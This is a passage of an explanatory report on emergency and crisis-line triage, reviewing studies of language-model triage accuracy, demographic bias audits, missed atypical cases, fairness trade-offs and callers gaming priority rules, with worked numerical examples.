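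Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, tested the models on the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German university hospital between October 2023 and February 2024. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The only set-up to pass 0.7 used a prompt that led the model through the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) step by step. The prompt seemed to matter more than the model's design or size. The models were also overconfident, with an average gap of 10 to 36 percentage points between their stated confidence and their accuracy. In 23% of the cases the researchers retested, the answers varied substantially between runs, so the same patient could get a different place in the queue if the model were run again.

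Benning and colleagues also asked whether each patient belonged in the emergency department or in the urgent-care practice alongside it, which decides the queue a patient joins. Kappa for this question never exceeded 0.30.

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (*Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 visits in Thessaloniki, Greece, from June 2024 to July 2025. Physicians, not nurses, had done the triage.

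| Model | Kappa against the physicians' levels |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| ChatGPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| ChatGPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

The best model matched the physician's level 61.7% of the time, and the models tended to overtriage. The models had less information than the physicians, who could see the patient. A single prompt also asked them for the ESI level, the right clinic in Greek capital letters and a forecast of admission, all formatted for a spreadsheet. Between 2% and 10% of the answers were unusable, depending on the model, so some of the spread in the table may reflect how well each model followed the instructions. A hospital that used the step-by-step prompting from the German study might get considerably better results from the same models.

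Some of the better-sounding results rest on very little data. For example, in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, Lansiaux (2026) trained three models on recordings of nurses interviewing patients in Lille, France. Out of 73,236 visits in seven months, only 657 had a usable recording and complete data. Fewer than ten nurses volunteered to record their interviews, probably at calmer moments. Only four of the 657 patients were at the most urgent level, far too few to show whether the models would identify such patients.

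Three senior physicians decided the correct triage level for each Lille patient without knowing the nurse's choice. The best model, which combined an older French language model called FlauBERT with boosted decision trees, matched their decisions in 90% of cases, far more often than the nurses did. But it scored 100% on the 526 cases it had trained on and only about 50% on the 131 it had not. Averaging those results over all 657 patients gives 90%, so the reported figure probably includes the training cases, and about 50% is a better estimate of the model's accuracy on new patients.

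A queue needs an order more than it needs labels, and some researchers have tested whether language models can judge which of two patients is more urgent. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026, *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*) gave GPT-5-mini notes on two children at a time, drawn from 228,104 visits, and asked which child was more urgent. It was right 73% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and did better when the children were further apart in acuity. According to Healthcare Dive, a language model in an earlier study of paired patient histories chose correctly 89% of the time. Neither result shows how well a model would order a waiting room of thirty, where most of the hard choices are between patients of similar urgency.

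### Why agreement with staff is a weak test

Suppose 100 seriously ill patients arrive and the nurses, like those in California, recognise 66 of them. A model that copies the nurses exactly has a kappa of 1 and misses the same 34 people. A better model that also catches 20 of the 34 has a lower kappa, because each of those 20 counts as a disagreement with the nurses. There is no single expert opinion to copy either, since the three senior physicians in Lille initially disagreed about 155 of the 657 patients.

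The problem gets worse when models are both trained and tested on the levels that staff assigned. In *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support*, Zhang, Guo and Gong (2026) gave eight small open models further training on hospital records labelled with those levels. Several then matched staff more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no such training. That is useful for a hospital that doesn't want to send patient data to an outside company, but part of the gain came from the small models learning the habits of the staff whose levels were used to score them. The researchers also excluded patients who died, for whom the assigned level matters most.

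Hospital admission is a more reliable measure. According to *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, the New York health system Mount Sinai compared how well a machine-learning model and over 500 nurses predicted admission in nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. The model was trained on more than a million past visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's gave no significant improvement over the model alone.

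The choice of measure can change which model looks best. In Thessaloniki, DeepSeek's triage levels came closest to the physicians', but Claude Sonnet 4 best predicted admission, flagging about 75% of the patients whom doctors admitted. ChatGPT-5 Instant flagged fewer than 25%.

The patients most likely to be admitted aren't always the ones who need help most urgently. A woman with a broken hip will certainly get a bed and can usually wait an hour for it, while a man with a severe allergic reaction needs an injection within minutes and may go home that evening. A queue sorted by the chance of admission would put her first. Lifesaving treatment in the first hour, one of the outcomes Sax and colleagues looked for, is closer to what triage is meant to predict. The Yale tool partly avoids this problem by using admission only to separate the less urgent levels.

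Triage from a finished record is easier than triage at the desk, where facts come out one at a time. Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, gave six language models a conversation between nurse and patient in five growing portions. The models picked out relevant details from the later portions, yet they assigned less and less probability to the correct triage level as the conversation went on. Their answers clustered around the middle levels and agreed with each other more than with the correct answers. Language models had written 425 of the 475 conversations, so results might differ with real patients. If the pattern holds, a hospital that used one model to check another would catch fewer errors than it expected.

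### A chatbot that advises whether to come in

A nurse who undertriages someone in the waiting room may still notice them getting worse, but no clinician is watching a person whose chatbot told them to stay at home.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai were testing it. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 medical scenarios, each with and without test results or examination findings. They ran each of the 60 versions 16 times, varying details such as whether a friend had said the symptoms weren't serious. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four answers, ranging from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

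The chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses (52%) to clear emergencies. That figure made headlines, but it comes from only two scenarios. One, a man with asthma who had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief, accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and the chatbot got all 128 responses right. The error rate across all six scenarios is 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often real users get bad advice, because both depend on which emergencies the researchers chose.

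In the asthma case, the chatbot wrote that the man's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, but then wrote that the findings didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. It handled obvious emergencies but failed on this one, where the danger was in what would happen over the next few hours.

Its behaviour with suicidal users was erratic. A banner linking to the 988 Lifeline appeared in all 16 runs for a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the researchers added normal blood test results to the same message, it appeared in none. It appeared for only four of 14 versions of such messages, and more reliably for a person who had not thought of a method than for those who had. Someone who doesn't see the banner may never join the crisis line's queue.

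In the *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer objected that 960 responses sounded like 960 tests when most of the variations had hardly changed the answers. Another thought that people in a true emergency would call 911 rather than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is free, available at all hours and can be used in an emergency.

### The dispute over the test

In the most substantial reply, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) of Macquarie University in Sydney argued that the test had caused much of the failure it measured. Real users don't make a chatbot pick a letter from A to D, restrict it to the information in the message or tell it not to ask questions. ChatGPT Health wasn't available where the researchers worked, so they ran an asthma case of their own on five other models, 25 times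 with the four lettered options and 25 times with a free-text answer.

| Model | Correct out of 25, choosing a letter | Correct out of 25, in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 | 25 |

Three models recommended hospital when they could answer in their own words, but mostly chose a less urgent option when they had to answer with a letter. Such a large effect from the answer format is a good reason not to treat 52% as the rate for ordinary users.

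This doesn't show that the product triages safely, though. Across all 17 Sydney scenarios, free text raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%, and two of the five tested models graded the answers. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the original Mount Sinai prompts, including the answer letters, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department every time, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in only 7 of 16 asthma runs. That is the reverse of the pattern in the table. The format clearly changes the answers, but not in a predictable direction. This is a problem for hospital software too, because a triage system has to assign a single level and can't qualify its answer in a paragraph.

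### Newer chatbots and real users

Later models have done better at spotting emergencies, at least in written cases. For *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (2026), Cai, Bi and colleagues gave 50 written cases to six chatbots on 15 August 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, Kimi 3.0 and the health assistant Ant Afu. The chatbots answered in their own words in Chinese, and urologists classified the advice. Sensitivity for emergencies was 100% for four of the six, 98.7% for Kimi and 93.3% for Claude. For 3 of the 25 emergencies, Claude failed to send the patient to hospital in at least one of three runs. Across all six chatbots, 28 of the 900 responses contained an error the urologists called dangerous, such as unsafe advice on self-treatment.

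Breathing problems remain harder to triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 undertriaged 8%, 16% and 22% of high-risk respiratory cases respectively. The samples are small (50 high-risk responses per model), but ChatGPT Health also made errors in this area of medicine.

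High sensitivity on written cases can also come with many unnecessary visits. In the urology test, half the cases were emergencies, and ChatGPT wrongly sent 4% of the others to hospital. Suppose 100,000 people ask a chatbot with the same error rates about their symptoms, and 1,000 of them have an emergency. It would send all 1,000 to hospital, along with 3,960 people who didn't need to go, and they would all join the same queue. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because the test deliberately used borderline cases as its non-emergencies.

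The Mount Sinai and Sydney teams disagreed about whether ordinary users fare better or worse than these tests suggest. Ramaswamy and colleagues expected worse, since people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues answered that in a real conversation the chatbot can ask about them. The best evidence so far supports Ramaswamy and colleagues. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes an experiment that randomly assigned members of the public to use either a language model or whatever they would normally consult. The model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but accuracy fell sharply when people supplied the information, partly because they left things out or misread the reply. The models in that experiment are older than those in the urology test, and newer ones may ask better questions.

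OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). But it launched the feature partly to advise people how urgently to see a clinician, which is triage. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher on the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that people need such tools because access to health care is limited. A person who can't reach a doctor at two in the morning may well be better off with a chatbot that is usually right than with nothing. Hospitals could help measure how often chatbots are wrong by asking patients who arrive very sick whether one had told them to wait.

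## Urgent cases that do not look urgent

Sensitivity is an average, so it can hide a group that the system mostly misses. In the invented service, the software flags 85 of the 100 urgent callers. Suppose 80 of the 100 describe their emergency in the usual way and 20 don't, because their symptoms are unusual or someone else is speaking for them. The software flags 76 of the 80 typical callers but only nine of the 20 atypical ones.

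| | Typical urgent callers | Atypical urgent callers | All urgent callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Flagged | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 45% | 85% |
| Mean wait | 31 minutes | 127 minutes | 50 minutes |

The atypical callers wait four times as long as the typical ones and account for 11 of the 15 misses, but a manager who checks only the last column sees nothing wrong. The atypical callers are still better off than if calls were answered in order of arrival, because the software flags them more often than the break-even rate of 17.5%.

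### When a common illness hides a rare emergency

Heart attacks without chest pain are a well-documented example. In *Hypothetical interventions on emergency ambulance and prehospital acetylsalicylic acid administration*, Møller, Rytgaard and colleagues (2022) studied 5,418 calls to Copenhagen's emergency number and medical helpline about people diagnosed with a heart attack in hospital within 24 hours. In 24% of the calls, staff had recorded a main symptom other than chest pain, such as breathlessness, dizziness or stomach pain. An ambulance with lights and sirens went to 40% of these patients, compared with 90% of those with chest pain.

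The common claim that women's heart attacks look different is partly true. Staff recorded no chest pain for 31% of the women and 21% of the men. Most women did report chest pain, and more than half of the patients without it were men. Patients without chest pain were also older, with a median age of 73.5, compared with 67.5 for those with it.

Heart attacks without chest pain are more often fatal. *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* reports that, in a separate registry, 1.3% of patients with typical chest pain died in hospital, compared with 9.0% of those with no chest or upper abdominal pain. Age and other illnesses probably explain part of the gap. Møller and colleagues estimated that sending an ambulance to everyone without chest pain would not by itself improve survival, but that giving aspirin to all such patients collected by ambulance might cut deaths within 30 days from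 12.8% to 7.4%. Crews had given it to only 37% of them. Suspecting a heart attack may therefore matter more than sending an ambulance faster.

Training on such calls would do little to teach a model this pattern. The two Copenhagen lines took nearly 1.8 million calls about people aged 30 or over during the study, and only 1,309 of them involved heart attacks of this kind that the researchers could analyse. Software that rated every dizzy caller as low-risk would almost always be right. Even a perfect estimate of risk based on the caller's words would be low, because most dizzy people aren't having a heart attack. Asking another question or taking a heart tracing would help more than a better model of the same words.

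A likely diagnosis can also lower the priority of symptoms that are dangerous whatever their cause. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three language models the same message about two weeks of headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, changing only the writer's age and sex. Each model answered each version 30 times.

| Sent to the emergency room | Men aged 25 | Women aged 25 | Men aged 65 | Women aged 65 |
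|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67% | 7% | 100% | 100% |

For young women, the models tended to suggest raised pressure in the skull, a condition that mostly affects women of childbearing age and that doctors usually manage in outpatient clinics. Claude and GPT more often listed a possible tumour for young men. The first diagnosis is indeed more likely in young women, but the condition can permanently destroy sight, so both possibilities need urgent investigation. Wong did not ask clinicians to triage the same message and tested only one set of symptoms, so the size of the gap between women and men may differ for other complaints.

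### Information that never reaches the system

A call-taker can miss a cardiac arrest when the caller mistakes gasping for breathing. In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) listened to 375 calls in Western Australia that call-takers had handled as cardiac arrests. In 32 of them the caller said at some point that the patient was breathing, and 22 of those patients were in arrest. Seven of the 11 patients whose callers mentioned gasping were also in arrest. The call-takers had already suspected an arrest in all these calls, so the study can't show how often the same words lead them to miss one.

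Some call-takers interviewed for *All sorts of colours of emotions* could hear gasping in the background while the caller insisted that the patient was breathing. Software that reads only a transcript misses that sound. Missing these cases can do serious harm, because *Association between agonal breathing and outcomes after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* cites research linking gasping to a better chance of recovering without serious brain damage.

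The same call-takers said that people confuse "breathing" with "bleeding" on the phone, particularly when caller and call-taker don't share a first language. A stroke can slur a caller's speech, making the transcript unreliable when the caller needs an ambulance fast. Seattle's technology officer warned the Fire Department about accents and disability, but the city has published nothing showing whether its software works for callers with either.

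People who speak for a patient may also play down the symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues included such remarks in their test of ChatGPT Health. The remarks shifted its advice, mostly towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026).

Blank fields in a record can mislead a model. *Beyond Vital Signs* (2026), a study of Korean emergency patients whom nurses had rated as less urgent, used a pain score of 0 for the 31% with no recorded score and a normal oxygen level for the 80% with no reading. Other ways of filling the gaps barely changed the model's overall accuracy. But when a score is missing because the patient can't describe their pain, the model still receives a 0, which means no pain.

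### When records show who got care

When staff miss a patient's illness, there is no record of it. The Copenhagen study, for example, could include only people whose heart attack a hospital had diagnosed.

Hospital admission, a common training label for emergency department models, has a similar weakness. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) examined 339,400 visits to one US children's emergency department. After adjustment for the main complaint, insurance, other illnesses and neighbourhood deprivation, Black children had 23% lower odds of admission than white children. Some of that gap may reflect unrecorded differences in severity. Cava Lab's *What Drives Disparities in Emergency Admissions?* (2025) points out that admission also depends on earlier decisions about tests and medicines.

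If staff admit Black children less often than equally ill white children, a model that predicts admission will learn to score Black children lower, and testing it on the same records won't reveal the error. Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, cite a similar error in a widely used health-care algorithm, which underestimated the needs of Black patients because it treated the cost of past care as a measure of illness.

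### One cut-off for people whose signs differ

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, usually brings a fever and a racing pulse. Some older people with sepsis have neither and simply become confused, and common heart medicines can keep the pulse slow. A rule that applies the same temperature and pulse limits to everyone will therefore miss more cases among older people. *Beyond Vital Signs* cites evidence that the Korean triage scale predicts outcomes less well for older patients.

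Giving each group its own cut-off could even out missed urgent cases, but it conflicts with another reasonable idea of fairness, called calibration. A score is calibrated if it means the same thing for everyone, so that half of the people who score 50% are urgent in every group. A calibrated score can still miss more urgent cases in one group than in another.

*Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes* cites Dutch studies in which about 14% of men and 8% of women who contacted urgent primary care with chest pain had a heart attack or a closely related condition. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of these patients a score of either 50% or 2%, and the service flags those who score 50%.

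| | 2,000 men | 2,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 50% | 500, of whom 250 are urgent | 250, of whom 125 are urgent |
| Score of 2% | 1,500, of whom 30 are urgent | 1,750, of whom 35 are urgent |
| All urgent patients | 280 (14%) | 160 (8%) |
| Urgent patients missed | 30 (11%) | 35 (22%) |

The model misses urgent women at twice the rate of urgent men, though the same score indicates the same chance of being urgent for both. To equalise the miss rates, the service would have to flag about 900 more women who each have a 2% chance of being urgent, while leaving out men with the same chance. About one in eight flagged women would then be urgent, compared with one in two flagged men.

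The underlying arithmetic is an identity, in which p is the share of a group that is urgent:

False-alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × sensitivity

If the proportion of cases that are urgent, p, differs between two groups, a model can't have the same positive predictive value, sensitivity and false-alarm rate for both, except in trivial cases such as a model that never makes a mistake. Young and Matthews credit the proof to Alexandra Chouldechova, who also co-wrote the study of call screeners' overrides.

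A single cut-off on a calibrated score is the more defensible starting point for a queue, because it gives people who are equally likely to be urgent the same priority. The best argument for a lower cut-off for women is that the records may be wrong. If doctors miss more heart attacks in women, a woman's recorded risk of 2% may really be 3% or 4%. *Sex Differences in Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a review of 446 articles, found that 70% of the results on diagnosis favoured men and 2% favoured women. Dutch triage staff already lean towards caution with women, giving an urgent code to 60% of women and 57% of men with chest pain, although the women's risk is lower. A quick test that separated urgent from non-urgent low scorers would reduce missed cases in both groups without changing either group's cut-off.

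### How unequal human triage is

Software has to make better decisions than the staff it would advise, whose errors also affect some groups of patients more than others. Zhang notes that in the northern California study of five million visits, Black men were 41% more likely than white women to be undertriaged.

Language is also associated with undertriage. Berkowitz, McCollum and Chamberlain (2025), in *Race, ethnicity, and language association with Undertriage in Pediatric emergency medicine*, found that the odds of undertriage were 1.6 times as high for families who preferred Spanish as for the comparison group, and 1.5 times as high for those who preferred another language other than English. If nurses undertriaged 5% of children in the comparison group, odds 1.6 times as high would mean they undertriaged about 8% of children whose families preferred Spanish. In earlier studies, by contrast,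 Black patients were at greatest risk.

Staff can underestimate urgency for some patients in a group and overestimate it for others. PECARN's *Not all kids are triaged equally* describes the research network's study of 78,411 visits by children with mental-health or behavioural problems. Black children had 28% higher odds of undertriage and 17% higher odds of overtriage, according to ALiEM's *Mistriaging of pediatric mental health conditions with ESI*, a summary for emergency clinicians. Averaging the two kinds of error would partly cancel them out.

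The evidence on sex is mixed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores in which 60% of women and 67% of men got pain relief, and the women waited longer. *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* followed 64,404 people with chest pain in Western Australia. Women were given less urgent triage levels than men matched on other characteristics. But among matched patients who had a heart problem or died within 30 days, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Nurses may have been right to rate many of the women as less urgent, or this smaller group may have been too small to reveal a gap.

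### Audits that change one detail in a record

An auditor can keep a patient's symptoms the same, change "man" to "woman", and see whether a model assigns a different level. Young and Matthews tested five language models this way, using 9,346 records from a Boston hospital. They also added an invented first name to each record and swapped it along with the gender.

The second column of results below comes from a run in which they removed name, age and sex from both versions. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the share of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent level minus the share in which the man did.

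| | Level changed when sex and name changed | Level changed with those details removed | Net disadvantage to women |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 4.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 0.5 points |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | −0.5 points |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | −1.8 points |

Young and Matthews treat the first column as evidence that all five models respond to sex. This is convincing for Gemini, which almost never changed its answer once the details were removed. But DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron still gave different levels about as often as before or more often, even though the two texts should then have been nearly identical, so much of their inconsistency is probably random. The last column is the better guide to bias because random changes go both ways and cancel out there. By that measure,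 DeepSeek and Gemini disadvantaged women, Nemotron slightly disadvantaged men, and the other two showed no clear direction.

The bias was strongest for chest pain. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 chest-pain pairs and the man less urgent in 10, and Gemini's ratio was nearly five to one. Gemini's bias also grew with the patient's age, whereas under human care the gap between women's and men's deaths after a heart attack is widest among younger patients. An auditor who looked only for patterns known from human care would have missed Gemini's increase with age.

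A larger mistake affected both sexes. Gemini matched the nurses' levels more closely than the other models did, but it gave level 2 to 78% of the patients whom nurses had put at level 1. The records didn't describe how patients looked, which is often how nurses recognise someone who needs immediate help.

No remedy worked for every model. Removing personal details nearly eliminated Gemini's inconsistency with little loss of accuracy, but it also removed age, which a triage nurse needs. Telling the models to ignore demographics raised the rate of changed triage levels from 13% to 34% in Mistral and from 10% to 38% in GPT-4.1-Nano.

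*Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to human triage decisions. The researchers trained a model to imitate the decisions in more than 140,000 admissions in Bordeaux, then swapped the sex in each test record. The model was 1.1 percentage points more likely to give the female version the less urgent level. With records from the Boston hospital, the gap was 2.2 points, so Gemini's net bias is within the range found in models trained on human decisions, and DeepSeek's is about twice as large. The researchers call the effect small and warn that it describes written records, not nurses' behaviour at the bedside. Retraining the model on records that didn't mention sex removed the gap.

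Social circumstances can affect a model's triage decisions more than sex does. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) added one phrase at a time to children's records, such as "uninsured" or "requires interpreter at triage". Although they told the models to ignore such facts, the nine models they analysed changed the urgency level in 5% to 41% of cases. A small model that they had trained further on triage cases changed it least often. That model still responded properly to medical facts, moving every child to a more urgent level when the added phrase described a seizure.

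Crowding affected the urgency level that model assigned, as it had for some nurses in full departments. When given a note that the child had arrived during an overnight or weekend surge, the model assigned a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.5% for a note about an ordinary weekday.

Zhang tested 32 such details on one older model, gpt-4o-mini, and about three quarters of them shifted its ratings. Some moved the rating in the same direction whether the phrase was favourable or unfavourable, as if only the topic mattered. The model also treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severity. White patients in the data were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to come by ambulance, so a model that is not given patients' race could still favour White patients.

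*Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports a larger audit, in which nine models gave 1.7 million recommendations on 1,000 emergency cases. Some groups were more often recommended urgent care or mental-health assessment they didn't need, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*. The ChatGPT Health test detected no significant effect of race, sex or barriers to care, but it used few scenarios and could easily have missed a gap of one or two points.

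Audits that change only a patient's recorded sex can't find the failures that leave heart attack patients without an ambulance. A model that doesn't take breathlessness into account will give a breathless patient too low a priority whether the record says "woman" or "man", so it will pass the audit. To find those failures, a service has to start from patients who turned out to be seriously ill and check how the system rated them, separately for each kind of symptom.

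### A second look at low-priority patients

Software can also look for people whom nurses have already undertriaged. *Beyond Vital Signs* covers 10,792 adults whom nurses at two Korean hospitals first put in the two least urgent levels. Staff later moved 8.7% of them to a more urgent level. The paper's model was designed to predict which ones, using 43 facts available at the triage desk.

Vital signs alone were of little use because these patients' were mostly normal. A standard score based on them ranked an upgraded patient above one who was not upgraded 58% of the time, compared with 72% for the full model. The model's most useful input was pain, followed by the time between the first symptoms and arrival. Upgraded patients had typically waited nine hours before coming in, compared with about five for the others, so a serious illness that starts slowly can look mild.

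Here is what the model would do for every 100 low-priority patients, about nine of whom staff would later upgrade:

| Cut-off for a second look | Patients to review | Upgrades caught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% risk | 25 | 5 |
| 5% risk | 53 | 7 |
| 3% risk | 86 | 8 |

Moving from the first cut-off to the second finds two more patients for 28 more reviews, and moving to the third finds about one more for another 32. Most of these patients would move up only to the middle level, as 94% of the upgrades did. The model learned only from undertriage that staff had noticed, or from patients who got worse while they waited. If nurses and doctors both overlook a certain kind of patient, the second look will probably miss them too.

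### Raising priority when in doubt

Reviews take staff time, so a service might instead automatically move callers up the queue when their urgency is unclear. Call-takers interviewed for *If you miss that first step in the chain of survival* do something similar when they treat uncertain breathing as a cardiac arrest and accept that some ambulances will be sent unnecessarily.

Suppose the invented service can identify 200 of the 825 unflagged callers as doubtful, perhaps because the line was bad or a neighbour was calling. These 200 include eight of the 15 missed urgent callers, seven atypical and one typical. The service could add all 200 to the flagged group or put them in a middle group behind it.

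| Mean wait in minutes | Original flag | Doubtful callers join the flagged group | Doubtful callers form a middle group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical urgent callers | 31 | 36 | 31 |
| Atypical urgent callers | 127 | 76 | 75 |
| Callers in the last group | 214 | 272 | 272 |

The middle group is better because it helps atypical callers just as much without delaying anyone who already had a flag. Either way, the 625 callers left at the back wait almost an hour longer, and seven of them are urgent. The gain also depends on how well the signs of doubt identify urgent callers. If the service chose 200 unflagged callers at random, it would include only three or four of the missed callers.

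When staff raise priority too readily, the priority levels no longer separate the most urgent cases from the others. Nurses put 83.5% of the children with mental-health or behavioural problems at level 2, and 57% of the visits were overtriaged. A child in immediate danger then waits in the same group as most of the others, and the nurse has to decide whom to see first without help from the level.

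## Gaming by callers, staff and agencies

Gaming means changing the record without changing the condition it is supposed to describe. People can learn to show any sign that a service uses to raise someone's priority. A caller can say the words that bring help sooner, a call-taker can pick the code that gets a vehicle sent, and an agency can move cases between categories until its figures meet a target.

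### Callers who learn the words

Callers who exaggerate are hard to count because a service rarely learns what they would otherwise have said. The best recent accounts come from outside the emergency services, where people have more time to work out how their answers on a form affect the response. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) describes about 600 hours of observation at three general practices in England. At two of them, doctors sorted every appointment request through an online system, and the triage doctor at one practice could face more than 300 requests a day. Patients had learned that phrases such as "complex patient" or "severe mental illness", or a well-chosen photograph, helped them get an urgent appointment. One woman ignored the questions and typed in every box, in capitals, that she needed to see someone.

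Dorata, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *I wish they heard my story rather than my conditions*, interviewed 12 people aged 18 to 26 about mental health assessments in the UK. One man had answered 10 to everything on a questionnaire because he thought a lower score would disqualify him from support. A woman had hidden how bad things were because she expected to be put in hospital if she told the truth. People shift their answers towards the outcome they want, so a crisis line that may send the police gives some callers a reason to sound less urgent than they are.

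In *Loops and hurdles*, which draws on 124 patient interviews, one patient had heard others "tell fibs" to get urgent appointments. Callers can also gain priority without lying. Another patient corrected a receptionist who had called her "Mrs" instead of "Doctor", after which the receptionist's tone changed and an emergency doctor could ring her. Software that reads messages would not respond to tone of voice, but people can write text to influence a language model.

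### What exaggeration does to the wait

In the invented service, the software flags 175 of every 1,000 callers and leaves 810 non-urgent callers unflagged. If 30% of those 810 learn to use the words that trigger a flag, another 243 people are flagged, for a total of 418. The software still catches the same 85 urgent callers, so its sensitivity stays at 85%, and a manager who watches only that figure sees no problem.

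| | Nobody exaggerates | 30% learn the words | All 810 learn them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged callers | 175 | 418 | 985 |
| Positive predictive value | 49% | 20% | 9% |
| Mean wait, flagged callers | 21 minutes | 29 minutes | 159 minutes |
| Mean wait, missed urgent callers | 214 minutes | 289 minutes | 26 hours |

When 30% exaggerate, the flagged urgent callers wait eight minutes longer. The 15 urgent callers the software missed and the 567 non-urgent callers who told the truth wait 75 minutes longer. In the last column, the flagged callers are nearly back to arrival order, and the 15 missed callers are behind everyone else. Real callers would hang up long before 26 hours, or ring back and use the words that get callers flagged.

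A single caller who exaggerates saves more than three hours and delays the other 999 by an average of about 12 seconds each. Hardly anyone would notice doing so little harm. The temptation also grows as more callers exaggerate, because the gap between the waits in the two queues widens from 192 minutes to 260 once 30% have learned what to say.

### Tightening the rules

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for sorting people. Contestant sees the rule and may alter the facts about themselves, at some cost, to get a better result. Jury wants to sort people by their original facts, so it has to choose a rule that accounts for the alterations. For a family of cost functions called separable, the researchers found efficient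 ways to learn a rule whose error rate is as close as you like to the lowest possible.

Suppose a crisis line asks callers to rate their distress from 0 to 10 and wants to give priority to those at 7 or above. If everyone is willing to add two points, a cut-off of 7 also gives priority to people who are really at 5. The service can foresee this and set the cut-off at 9. People at 7 and 8 then qualify by adding two points, people at 5 and 6 still miss the cut-off, and the sorting is as accurate as if nobody had lied.

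That result depends on everyone exaggerating. Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy assuming that Contestant always makes the best available move. A truthful caller at 8 loses the priority they would have had under the old rule. So does anyone who can't exaggerate by the extra two points, perhaps because they speak little English, feel ashamed or have a parent describing the problem for them. Later work such as *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (2024) treats this as a question of fairness between groups.

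Many people already struggle to present their case, and some join the wrong queue. Turner, Morris and colleagues (2021), in *Unintended consequences of online consultations*, interviewed English patients who didn't know who would read their online form and so didn't know how to explain themselves. A patient in a Swedish study, *Patients' Experiences With Using a Digital Platform for Chat-Based Consultation*, wondered how much to write "to be taken seriously". One patient in *Loops and hurdles* described waiting in a phone queue and then being too breathless for the receptionist to hear, so the practice hung up. Doctors who answered the BMA's *Survey of GP practices in England* said patients had accidentally sent emergencies through the online system.

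*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) proposes another deterrent, the risk of an audit. Audits can deter people and organisations that have something to lose and records an inspector can check, so they suit an ambulance trust much better than an anonymous caller who rings once in a panic.

### Discounting suspected exaggerators

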